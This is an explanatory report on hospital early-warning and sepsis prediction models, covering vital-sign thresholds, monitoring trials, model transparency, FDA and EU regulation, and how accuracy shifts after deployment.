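A low oxygen reading is less informative on a ward where nearly every patient has one. Dong and Yang cite a study of abdominal surgery in which continuous monitors recorded an oxygen saturation below 92% in 98% of patients, while routine checks found it in 16%. An alarm set at that threshold would sound for almost every patient, so it wouldn't help a nurse decide whom to visit first.

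In *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds*, Aagaard, Olsen and colleagues (2026) assessed 1,492 medical and surgical patients from six studies by the WARD project (Wireless Assessment of Respiratory and circulatory Distress), which is based at hospitals in Copenhagen. They tested whether the time a patient spent beyond vital-sign limits taken from NEWS during one day predicted a serious complication within 30 days. About 30% of the patients had such a complication. The five limits had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

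Patients who later had a complication spent an average of 370 minutes of the day with an oxygen saturation below 92%, compared with 376 minutes for the other patients. An alarm set to sound after an hour below that limit would have flagged 81% of the patients who had a complication and 83% of those who did not.

This was a harsh test because, in the analysis of heart and breathing rates, 283 of the 326 patients with complications had them after monitoring ended, and nobody should expect a pulse reading to predict a complication three weeks later. For the 43 patients whose complication came during monitoring, the best single limit, a pulse above 91 beats per minute for 56 minutes, had an AUROC of 0.65. The researchers also tested each vital sign alone, so their results don't show that the NEWS total fails.

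### Trials of worn sensors

Rigshospitalet's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts* (2020) is the registry entry for the project's randomised trial on surgical wards. Dong and Yang report that the trial enrolled 400 patients and sent alarms to the nurses' phones. The total time patients spent with severely abnormal vital signs did not fall significantly, although they spent less time with an oxygen saturation below 88%. In 28% of cases in the alarm group, there was no record of staff acknowledging or responding to an alarm.

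University Hospital Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg has completed a companion trial on medical wards, *Automated Alerts of Patient Deterioration vs. Routine Monitoring of High-risk Patients*. However, Dong and Yang's review, which covers publications up to May 2026, includes no results from it.

Khanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in a trial on two surgical wards, which switched about every four weeks between visible and hidden monitoring. The analysis covered 798 higher-risk patients. In the first 48 hours, patients spent a median of 71 minutes with an oxygen saturation below 90% when monitoring was visible and 104 minutes when it was hidden. Time with low blood pressure or a fast pulse did not clearly differ. There were fewer transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) and fewer deaths (4 against 7) with visible monitoring, but chance could explain both differences.

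It is unclear how the nurses reduced the time patients spent with low oxygen, because about the same share of patients started oxygen therapy in both groups (55% and 54%). The nurses may have sat patients up or asked them to breathe deeply. They may also have straightened loose finger probes, which would improve the readings but not the patients' actual oxygen levels. The researchers couldn't find out because the wards documented bedside responses too poorly.

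*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications*, the SHEPHERD trial, measured new disability three months after surgery. It occurred in 39.1% of the monitored patients and 43.7% of the others. The pandemic ended the trial at 57% of its planned size, and all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals could account for the gap.

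Non-randomised studies report much larger benefits than randomised trials. According to Dong and Yang, *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* found that patients who had only periodic checks had 2.8 times the odds of a combined bad outcome. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but the comparison group may still have been sicker if it included patients too confused or restless to wear a monitor. The trials are a better guide to what a ward should expect, and they support a modest reduction in low oxygen.

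### Breathing rate from the heart monitor

Many ward patients already wear an ECG heart monitor, and its trace contains signs of breathing, such as the height of the heartbeats rising and falling as the chest moves. In *Continuous Determination of Respiratory Rate in Hospitalized Patients using Machine Learning*, Kite, Ayers and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the average breathing rate from one minute of a single ECG lead. They used 239,099 hours of recordings from 17,441 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. The training labels came from impedance monitoring, in which electrodes detect changes in the chest's electrical resistance as it expands.

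They tested the network in three ways. Capnography, the reference in one of the tests, measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

| Test patients | Reference | Average error (breaths a minute) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | Impedance | 0.76 | 90% |
| Same hospital | Capnography | 1.05 | 76% |
| Another hospital | Impedance | 1.78 | 60% |

The network kept most of its accuracy when tested against a different reference, but lost more at a different hospital. Some of that loss may be due to the monitors. The impedance devices at Massachusetts General sometimes counted each breath twice, and those at the other hospital behaved differently, so an apparent error by the network could be a wrong label.

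An average error of 1.78 breaths a minute still allows staff to follow a trend, but it can change a patient's NEWS total, which rises by two points when the rate goes from 20 to 21. Nurses' counts are not a fully reliable reference either, because they cluster on even numbers when nurses have no monitor to copy from.

The larger doubt is whether the results apply to wards. Intensive care provided 96% of the training hours and all of the recordings from the other hospital. In the capnography test, 89% of the recordings came from patients with breathing tubes. A ventilator often sets a steady breathing rate, which is easier to estimate than the rate of someone who is walking.

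Kite and colleagues applied the network to 176 patients, most of them on ordinary wards, who needed a breathing tube within four hours of an emergency call. The patients' average breathing rate began to rise about ten hours before the call and ended up roughly 20% higher than 12 hours earlier. Some patients showed no rise, and in one of the examples the rate fell. The analysis did not include ward patients who stayed well for comparison, so it cannot show how many false alarms a 20% rise would cause.

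### Children and maternity patients

Some groups' normal vital signs differ so much from most adults' that moving a threshold won't help. A healthy newborn might have a pulse of 140, a breathing rate of 40 and a systolic pressure of 70. NEWS would give that baby nine points, enough to summon an emergency team. The Royal College of Physicians says staff should not use NEWS for children under 16 or pregnant patients. Normal values also change throughout childhood, so a model for children has to account for age to distinguish a calm toddler's readings from a sick teenager's.

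Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026) describes ACCORD, a model that the university is developing with Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. It will use dozens of measurements in place of the hospital's current points score. Mark Mai, an intensive care doctor at the hospital, says that children can look fine and then "fall off a cliff". Children who need emergency treatment on reaching intensive care die much more often than those moved there in a controlled way. Such emergencies are rare enough that nurses get little practice at recognising the first signs, and developers have few cases to learn from.

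The shortage is worse in maternity care. Pregnancy raises the resting pulse and labour raises it further, so ordinary adult limits fit poorly. Yet the Boston data include only one Sepsis-3 case among 1,397 maternity admissions. With one case, the AUROC is the share of other patients who scored lower. It was 0.80 under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which also had one case. The published interval around the first figure, 0.78 to 0.81, is narrow only because it comes from resampling the same records, which contain no other Sepsis-3 case. The 0.80 is therefore not evidence that the model works in maternity care.

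### Should each ward have its own threshold?

Giving a ward its own threshold changes only how many alerts the ward receives and how many cases the model misses there, not how the model ranks the ward's patients. If a given score meant the same risk on every ward, a single threshold would find the most cases for any total number of alerts, because it would always flag the patients at highest risk.

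The same score often corresponds to different risks on different wards. Suppose a score of 20 goes with a 10% risk of sepsis on a medical ward but a 4% risk on a surgical ward, where operations raise many patients' pulse and temperature. If both wards used a threshold of 20, the surgical nurses would answer many more useless alerts. Raising their threshold to the score at which the risk reaches 10% would make a borderline alert equally worth answering on both wards. Staffing is another reason to set different thresholds, since a ward with one nurse for every ten patients at night can answer fewer alerts than a ward with one for every four. This reason largely disappears if a central team answers alerts for the whole hospital, as Duke's does.

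In Boston, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department. At 18, the model caught 69% of the sepsis cases among these admissions, and 19.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That PPV is well above the 11.4% for all patients at a threshold of 9, but sepsis was also more than three times as common among the admissions. Flagged admissions were about twice as likely to have sepsis as admissions overall, whereas at a threshold of 9, flagged patients were nearly four times as likely to have it as patients overall. A threshold of 18 would still have flagged 36% of the admissions, probably too many for most wards to check.

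A hospital that chooses a separate threshold for each ward soon runs short of cases. The nine Boston hospitals had 210 Sepsis-3 cases among planned surgical admissions in five and a half months, an average of about 23 each. If a model caught 60% of 23 cases, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Most hospitals would have to divide those cases among several wards, which would make the margin for each ward even wider.

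The WARD results show that a search for tailored limits can easily mislead. Aagaard and colleagues tried 6,456 limits for particular kinds of complication. One of the best was a pulse above 104 for at least 36 minutes, which had an AUROC of 0.82 for respiratory complications during monitoring. It caught all eight patients who had one, but with so few patients, the true sensitivity could be as low as 63%. It would also have flagged about 270 of the 751 patients without any complication, so only about 3% of its flags would have been correct. The researchers chose and tested the limits on the same patients, and say the limits need testing on new ones.

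For complications of any kind, the best pulse limit was 95 beats per minute for surgical patients and 107 for medical patients, with different durations. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56, and neither was clearly better than guessing. The difference between the two limits may be due entirely to chance.

Separate thresholds can also confuse staff. If the emergency department used 9 and the wards used 18, a patient with a score of 12 would trigger an alert in the emergency department but not after moving to a ward, even if their condition hadn't changed. The ward nurse might reasonably think the patient had improved. If each ward had its own threshold, a doctor covering four wards at night would have to remember what the same score meant on each one. Showing the estimated risk beside the score would help, as would carrying any open alert over when the patient moves.

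A sensible compromise is to set thresholds for a few types of unit, such as emergency, general wards and intensive care, and to let a single ward depart from its group only as evidence builds up. Statisticians often do this by averaging the ward's own result with the group's, giving the ward's result a weight of

$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

where n is the ward's number of cases and k is larger when wards of that type are more alike. With k at 70, a ward with 30 cases would give its own result a weight of 30%.

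A ward can gather evidence about a warning system faster from nurses' judgements of its alerts than from cases of sepsis. In *Continuous Versus Intermittent Postoperative Monitoring on Surgical Ward Oxygen Interventions*, a trial of 150 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, nurses classified each alert as informative, important, critical or false. A ward that did this for a month would learn which alerts its nurses find useless, but not which patients the system had missed.

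## Who can check a model when its data and code are private?

Usually only the hospital that runs a model can check it properly, because that hospital has both the model's scores and the patients' records. Most independent tests of the Epic models came from researchers at hospitals that used them. Regulators see more of a developer's evidence than the public does, but many hospital models never go through regulatory review.

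### Four things that may be closed

When people call a model private, they may mean that outsiders cannot see its training data, its test data, the model itself or the records of how it performs in use. A developer or hospital can share any one of these without sharing the others.

| If this is closed | An outsider cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the patients resembled those at another hospital, and how the developers decided who had the event |
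| Test data | Whether the reported accuracy is right, and how it would change under another definition or with other patients included |
| Model | What score a new patient would get, and which measurements drive it |
| Results in use | How many alerts staff receive now, how many are right and what happens to the patients |

When training data are private, outsiders can't see the developer's early choices. A hospital may learn that a model was trained on 400,000 encounters and still not know whether any of them were in maternity care, or whether the developer dated sepsis from the first antibiotic. Private test data also make it hard to prove that a developer's choices made the model look better than it is. Critics of the Hypotension Prediction Index worked out from published methods and curves that its developers had left out moments that were hard to predict, but only people with the records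 could recalculate the AUROC.

A hospital can measure a private model's performance without seeing its formula, as long as it can run the model. Singh's team at Michigan needed only the Epic model's scores and the patients' outcomes to calculate an AUROC of 0.63. Keeping the formula private mainly prevents researchers from explaining the model's results, and it stops anyone from testing the model at a hospital that hasn't bought it. By contrast, the Royal College of Physicians publishes the whole NEWS chart, so anyone with suitable records can test it, and researchers in Abu Dhabi, Connecticut and North Carolina have done so.

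When a model's code is public and its data are private, other hospitals can run the model on their own patients, but outsiders cannot confirm the original figures. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should state whether others can obtain their data and code, but they can comply by stating that neither is available.

### Reasons for keeping them closed

Patient privacy is the strongest reason to keep the data private. Even with names removed, a neighbour or local reporter might recognise a 93-year-old with a rare disease who entered a small hospital on a known date. Doctors' notes make patients easier to identify because they mention relatives, jobs and places. American law allows a hospital to release records once it has removed a fixed list of identifiers, or once an expert judges the risk of identification to be very small. European law is stricter and treats records as personal data for as long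 as someone could reasonably trace them to a patient.

Making records safe to release also removes information a tester needs. MIMIC, a public database from Boston, shifts each patient's dates by a random amount but keeps the intervals between events. A researcher can still see that sepsis began nine hours after admission, but not whether the model got worse in the month the laboratory changed its equipment.

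Companies have a fair commercial reason to keep a model private, because a competitor could quickly copy years of work from the published weights of a logistic regression. This reason is much weaker for results, because a sensitivity, a PPV and a count of alerts don't let a competitor copy the model. Nor do they identify any patient if the groups are large enough. Hospitals may have a less respectable reason for withholding results, because figures on missed cases could attract lawsuits and bad publicity.

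Outsiders can learn a lot from such totals, as records on another kind of medical AI show. Through a public-records lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records on a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share approved rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. Public-records laws generally don't cover private hospitals.

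### What the public databases hold

Researchers without a hospital's cooperation mostly use four public databases of intensive care records. Access is free, but users must complete training and sign an agreement not to identify patients.

| Database | Hospitals | Intensive care stays | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1 (Boston) | about 94,000 | 2008–2022 |
| eICU | 208 (United States) | about 201,000 | 2014–2015 |
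| HiRID | 1 (Bern) | about 34,000 | 2008–2016 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 1 (Amsterdam) | about 23,000 | 2003–2016 |

The records include vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and outcomes. HiRID has the most detail over time, with many bedside measurements stored every two minutes. Together the databases cover 211 hospitals in three countries, and 208 of those hospitals are in eICU. Much of the data is more than ten years old.

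Without these databases, outside testing would be much rarer. A later review by Rockenschaub and other colleagues covered 572 studies of machine-learning models for predicting deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them, about 15%, included an external validation, and most of those used MIMIC or eICU. Much of the field's outside testing has therefore relied on data from the same few hospitals.

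Intensive care records are of little use for testing a model designed for general wards, and adding more of them would not help. Ward models are usually built to predict transfer to intensive care, which has already happened to every patient in a database that starts at intensive care admission. Such a database leaves out patients who stayed well on the ward, so nobody can count the false alerts they would have caused. It also leaves out patients who died on the ward without reaching intensive care, the group it is most important for a warning system to identify.

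The measurements also differ. A model that receives a pulse reading every few minutes in Bern would get one only every four to eight hours on a ward. MIMIC-IV includes laboratory results and prescriptions from outside intensive care and has a companion dataset of emergency visits. But it lacks the vital signs that nurses routinely record on ordinary wards, so researchers could not calculate NEWS for most ward patients.

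Researchers also cannot use public data to test a closed model unless its owner supplies the software. Even then, some products need inputs that ordinary records rarely contain.

### Testing without sharing records

Hospitals can test a model together without sharing patient records. A coordinator writes one analysis, and each hospital runs it on its own computers and sends back only the totals. For every possible threshold, the hospital reports four counts: patients correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, missed and correctly not flagged. For a score from 0 to 100, it sends about 400 numbers instead of perhaps 50,000 records. The coordinator can use these counts to calculate each site's sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC.

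Adding the counts together would let the largest hospital dominate the result. Statisticians usually average the hospitals' results instead:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum w_i \theta_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here θᵢ is the result at hospital *i*, sᵢ is its standard error, and τ measures how much the hospitals truly differ. If every hospital has plenty of cases, sᵢ is small compared with τ, so all the hospitals count about equally, whatever their size.

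The average matters less to a new hospital than the spread. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 for the second Epic model at four health systems. The average is 0.87 and the standard deviation 0.046. If the four were a random sample of health systems, the range likely to contain a fifth system's result would be

$$0.87 \pm 3.18 \times 0.046 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}}$$

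or from about 0.71 up to the maximum of 1. The multiplier of 3.18 is large because four results give only a rough idea of how much hospitals vary. More patients at the same four systems would hardly narrow the range. Twenty smaller hospitals would narrow it a great deal, and they could take part without pooling any records.

A second method is to send the model to the data, as teams did in the PhysioNet sepsis competition. A company could supply a sealed program that returns scores without exposing its code, so the hospital wouldn't have to share its records. A neutral organisation would have to run the test, or at least set the definition of sepsis and the exclusions in advance.

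Summary statistics can still expose a patient if a group is small. For example, the AUROC for the single maternity case in the Boston silent trial shows that patient's rank among the others. For this reason, hospitals often withhold counts below about ten, which makes rare groups hard to study.

The more serious weakness is that nobody sees all the records. If one hospital matches the wrong field to "creatinine", or leaves out patients who died in the emergency department, the coordinator receives a plausible number with no sign of the mistake. Comparing the spread of each measurement across sites, as Moor and colleagues did, would catch only some of these errors. Each hospital also needs someone who can prepare the data.

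### How many hospitals test their models

Many American hospitals that use predictive models do not test them on their own patients. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered. About 65% of them used predictive models. Among those users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. About 40% of all the hospitals that answered therefore used models and had checked their accuracy locally.

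According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 92% of the hospitals with predictive models used them to predict how inpatients would fare, and 79% had models from the company that supplied their health record system.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that took one from their record vendor. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a health system also tested more often. It is unsurprising that hospitals that build models test them more, since they have the staff to do so, but this leaves many bought models, which outsiders know least about, with no local check.

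A later federal survey gives a somewhat better picture. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from ASTP, the government office responsible for health records, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch. Fewer did so for all or most of their models, so a hospital could count as evaluating its models even if it had not tested the sepsis alert it was using.

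Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports and cover models for scheduling as well as for illness. A hospital that answered "yes" might have run a year-long silent trial or spent an afternoon checking figures in a spreadsheet. In the federal survey, three-quarters of hospitals held several groups accountable for evaluation. This may bring in more expertise, or each group may assume that another is doing the work. Neither survey reports the accuracy the hospitals found, so even the completed tests don't help other hospitals choose a model.

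### When the FDA treats a warning system as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many kinds of medical software before a company may sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must use ordinary medical information to make recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently.

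Early-warning systems do not fit this exemption well. A model that analyzes the heart's waveform fails the first condition. A nurse who receives only a bed number and a risk level cannot review the basis for the warning, and may have little time to try.

The FDA's guidance on which decision-support software counts as a device has changed twice in recent years. MedTech Dive reports that in 2022 the agency clarified that software that gives a risk score or the probability of a condition should count as a device. According to FDA slides, the current version was issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. The agency's commissioner presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and does not fundamentally change the FDA's approach.

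For early-warning systems, the important change is in how the FDA treats software for time-critical decisions. The 2022 version automatically excluded such software from the exemption. The FDA removed most of that language in 2026, according to the National Law Review, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The agency's examples are clearer than its general wording. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, lists time-critical alarms for stroke or sepsis among the functions the FDA still treats as devices. A company that sells a sepsis alert will therefore probably need authorisation. It is less clear whether a model that predicts general deterioration 24 hours ahead would need it.

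FDA guidance describes the agency's thinking but is not binding, and MedTech Dive noted in 2024 that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency had never reviewed. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an alert has passed federal review just because the software is on sale.

### Sepsis ImmunoScore and other authorised products

The FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, on 2 April 2024. The software averages the results of 1,000 decision trees, using up to 22 inputs, and places each patient in one of four risk categories. The FDA (2024) limited its use to patients with suspected sepsis for whom staff have already ordered a blood culture. It therefore helps with diagnosis and triage, and is not an early-warning system that monitors all patients on a ward.

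Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that the developers built the model on 2,366 encounters and tested it on 393 more from the same group of hospitals, then on 698 from three others. Clinicians who could read the whole chart decided which test patients had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.80 at the original group of hospitals and 0.81 at the other three.

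The results for the four categories are more useful than the AUROC. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a result multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis. The third column gives the approximate risks when these ratios are applied to the external group, in which 21.6% of patients had sepsis.

| Category | Likelihood ratio | Risk of sepsis | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 3% | 0.0% |
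| Medium | 0.5 | 12% | 1.9% |
| High | 2.1 | 37% | 8.7% |
| Very high | 8.3 | 70% | 18.2% |

A "very high" result would be right far more often than a typical sepsis alert, largely because doctors had already selected the patients. At Tufts, where 3.3% of all stays involved sepsis, the same ratio would give a risk of only 22%.

The FDA improved the study by directing the developers to analyze patients from new hospitals separately. They had planned a single test group that came partly from the training hospitals. The agency also agreed to count patients who already had sepsis when first assessed, reasoning that the treatment is the same. That is reasonable for a diagnostic aid, but it means that the headline AUROC measures detection of existing sepsis as well as prediction.

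The external test is small for a product that any American hospital may buy. It included 698 patients, of whom 151 had sepsis. Two hospitals contributed 633 of the patients, and a veterans' hospital in Chicago contributed the other 65. If sepsis was as common there as in the whole group, about 14 of those 65 had it, which is too few to establish whether the software works at that hospital.

Outsiders would struggle to repeat the test on public records. The software gives no result without procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two blood markers of infection and inflammation. Procalcitonin influenced the model more than any other input. An outside laboratory measured both markers for the study, but many hospitals don't order them routinely, so the software could not calculate a score from those hospitals' past records.

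The authorisation made a good deal of information public. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the agency's summary, gives the company's required target, an AUROC above 0.75, and a second result of 0.84 for a stricter way of combining three physicians' judgements. The summary counts 746 patients in the validation study, 48 more than the journal article, possibly because the article included only patients with a valid score. The article also gives five participating hospitals in its text but lists six in a table. Outsiders can find such discrepancies in public documents, but they need the underlying records to resolve them.

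The order also sets rules for later products of the same type. Companies must test on patients whose data were not used for training, justify their definition of sepsis, and report results by site and demographic group. They must also examine what happens when inputs are missing. The labelling must describe the patients, the results and the situations in which the software may perform poorly. After launch, companies must monitor accuracy and have procedures for telling users how well the product currently performs. The rules don't require them to release patient records or code, or to report current performance to the public.

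Other authorised products went through different reviews. In 2024 the FDA cleared eCART, a model for general deterioration that began at the University of Chicago and is sold by the company AgileMD. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. 510(k) clearance does not require a trial showing that the product reduces deaths.

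The FDA authorised the Hypotension Prediction Index in 2018, four years before Enevoldsen and Vistisen showed how the choice of test data could have inflated its reported accuracy. FDA review helps screen models, but it has not replaced criticism by outsiders who can see the methods.

### The US disclosure rule and its withdrawal

Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record systems have had to disclose information about any predictive tool they supply with those systems. HHS (2023) called the rule the first of its kind and said that certified systems supported care at more than 96% of American hospitals. The rule therefore applied to sepsis models that the FDA had never reviewed.

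The rule required 31 facts about each tool, in a list often called a model card. They included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Users had to be able to see these facts, but the developer did not have to publish them. No independent party had to confirm them, so a company could comply by reporting flattering results from its own test. Still, a hospital could have learned from such a card that a developer had defined sepsis by billing codes.

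The government has now withdrawn the model-card requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is responsible for it, first proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It still drops the model cards, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements remain in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, the date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

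ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, adds that developers will have more time to support hospitals' technology needs.

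The first argument is true but misses the cards' main use, which is to inform the committee that decides whether to buy the model. That committee has reason to read how a developer chose its training data, even if a nurse on a night shift does not. Nonalgorithmic reports that some of the public comments made this point. A large majority of the comments opposed the removal. The appeal to the FDA is also weak for the many tools that the agency has not reviewed.

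However, the FDA's order requires developers of authorised sepsis software to keep monitoring it after deployment, so Nonalgorithmic goes too far in stating that no federal requirement now obliges developers to monitor deployed tools. The statement seems right for tools the FDA has not reviewed, and hospitals will have to write both disclosure and monitoring into their contracts for these. A large health system can insist on such terms, but a rural hospital that takes the model bundled with its record system has much less bargaining power.

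### EU duties and their dates

A company that sells an early-warning system in the European Union normally has to meet medical device rules, which require clinical evidence and follow-up after sale. The AI Act, a 2024 law, adds duties for software it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. Developers of these systems will have to document their training and test data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and tell hospitals how accurate the system is and where it may fail.

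Those duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament says the duties are delayed until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Most early-warning systems should fall under the later date. Software that sorts patients on arrival in an emergency department might fall under the earlier one, because the AI Act lists emergency triage separately.

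The duties could also be reduced before they apply. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, written before the final text, medical devices were expected to remain under both sets of rules, while machinery received an exemption. But the Commission may limit AI Act requirements where the law covering a product already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

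Most of the information will go to regulators and customers. Developers must give the technical file to authorities and the accuracy figures to hospitals that use the system. Device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, which excludes most ward software. From August 2028, a hospital in Munich should be able to demand a supplier's accuracy figures, but an outside researcher will still need the hospital's permission and records to recalculate them.

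## What changes after a system is switched on?

After launch, a hospital's patients, tests and treatments keep changing, so a model's accuracy can drift from what the hospital measured beforehand. The system also changes what staff do, which alters the records the hospital would use to judge it and can make the model look better or worse than it is.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model across four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They treated a score of 6 or more as an alert and counted at most one per patient per day.

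| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, 14% of the remaining patients would have triggered the same 953 alerts. The actual share was 21% because about 400 more patients a day crossed the threshold.

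The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave of COVID-19 went to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment for a viral one. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts.

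The number of alerts was still normal in the week beginning on day 7 but was 50% higher two weeks later. Retraining could not have helped in time, because a hospital first needs records of what happened to the new kind of patient. Until then, it can only raise the threshold or turn the alerts off. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems using such models have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. Somebody must have the authority to do this at weekends, and the wards need a fallback such as NEWS.

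### How preventing events lowers measured accuracy

Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff do act, and they prevent deterioration in 20 of those 40 patients.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
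| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Events per 1,000 patients | 50 | 30 |

The model gives every patient the same score in both columns, yet its measured PPV halves. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can appear less accurate because its alerts led to successful treatment, and that the most effective treatments may produce the worst apparent accuracy. Only the results for unflagged patients stay the same, because no alert changed their care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) therefore warns against assuming that a high AUROC after launch is good and a low one is bad.

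A hospital should not be too quick to attribute a falling PPV to prevented events, since the model may have got worse. If staff are preventing 20 events per 1,000 patients, the total should fall from 50 to 30 per 1,000. If the total has not fallen, prevented events are unlikely to explain a low PPV. At Duke, nurses generally ignored the old NEWS alerts, so successful treatment can hardly explain the alerts' low PPV.

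Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. They contain 100 patients with worrying vital signs, of whom only 20 deteriorated, so the new model gives similar patients a risk of 20% instead of 40%. If the hospital sends alerts at 30%, staff no longer get alerts about these patients and stop treating them early, and the number who deteriorate returns to 40 in every 100. Staff need to know a patient's risk if nobody acts on the model, but the new records no longer show this.

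### When an alert helps to create the diagnosis

Alerts can instead raise measured accuracy, because many sepsis definitions, including the one Chan and colleagues used, count organ failure as sepsis only if staff also ordered a culture or antibiotics. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients would meet such a definition without an alert. Another 30 have organ failure from other causes, such as dehydration, and nobody suspects an infection. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 of the 30 as a precaution. Those 10 now count as having sepsis, so the PPV rises from 20% to 30%. The model also appears to have warned of all 10 cases, because each alert came before the order that completed the definition.

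Alerts probably change what staff order. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled earlier studies, linked alerts to faster and more complete delivery of the standard first steps of sepsis care. It found signs of publication bias in the results for antibiotic timing and lactate tests, so the true effect may be smaller.

A silent trial can provide a baseline for detecting this bias. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* ran a model on past records, so no alert could have influenced care. The model flagged 3,532 stays. Within 48 hours, staff took relevant cultures in 23.9% of them and gave anti-infective drugs in 13.2%, but only 6.9% developed sepsis. A hospital could collect the same figures before and after launch. If cultures and recorded sepsis jump among flagged patients, but the share of cultures that grow bacteria falls,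 the alerts are probably creating some of the recorded cases.

Both biases can occur at once. Prevented cases lower the PPV and prompted orders raise it, so a steady PPV doesn't rule out either one.

### Simulations of the feedback

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much treatment distorts the measured accuracy of an unchanged model. In an experiment first published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, they used a published model and its patients' records to simulate treating some flagged patients who had received no treatment. Among those who had deteriorated, they changed a chosen share of the outcomes to good ones. The measured AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more common and more effective. In a later simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made the measured sensitivity about 40% too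 low and the PPV about 65% too low. A true PPV of 40% would then appear as 14%.

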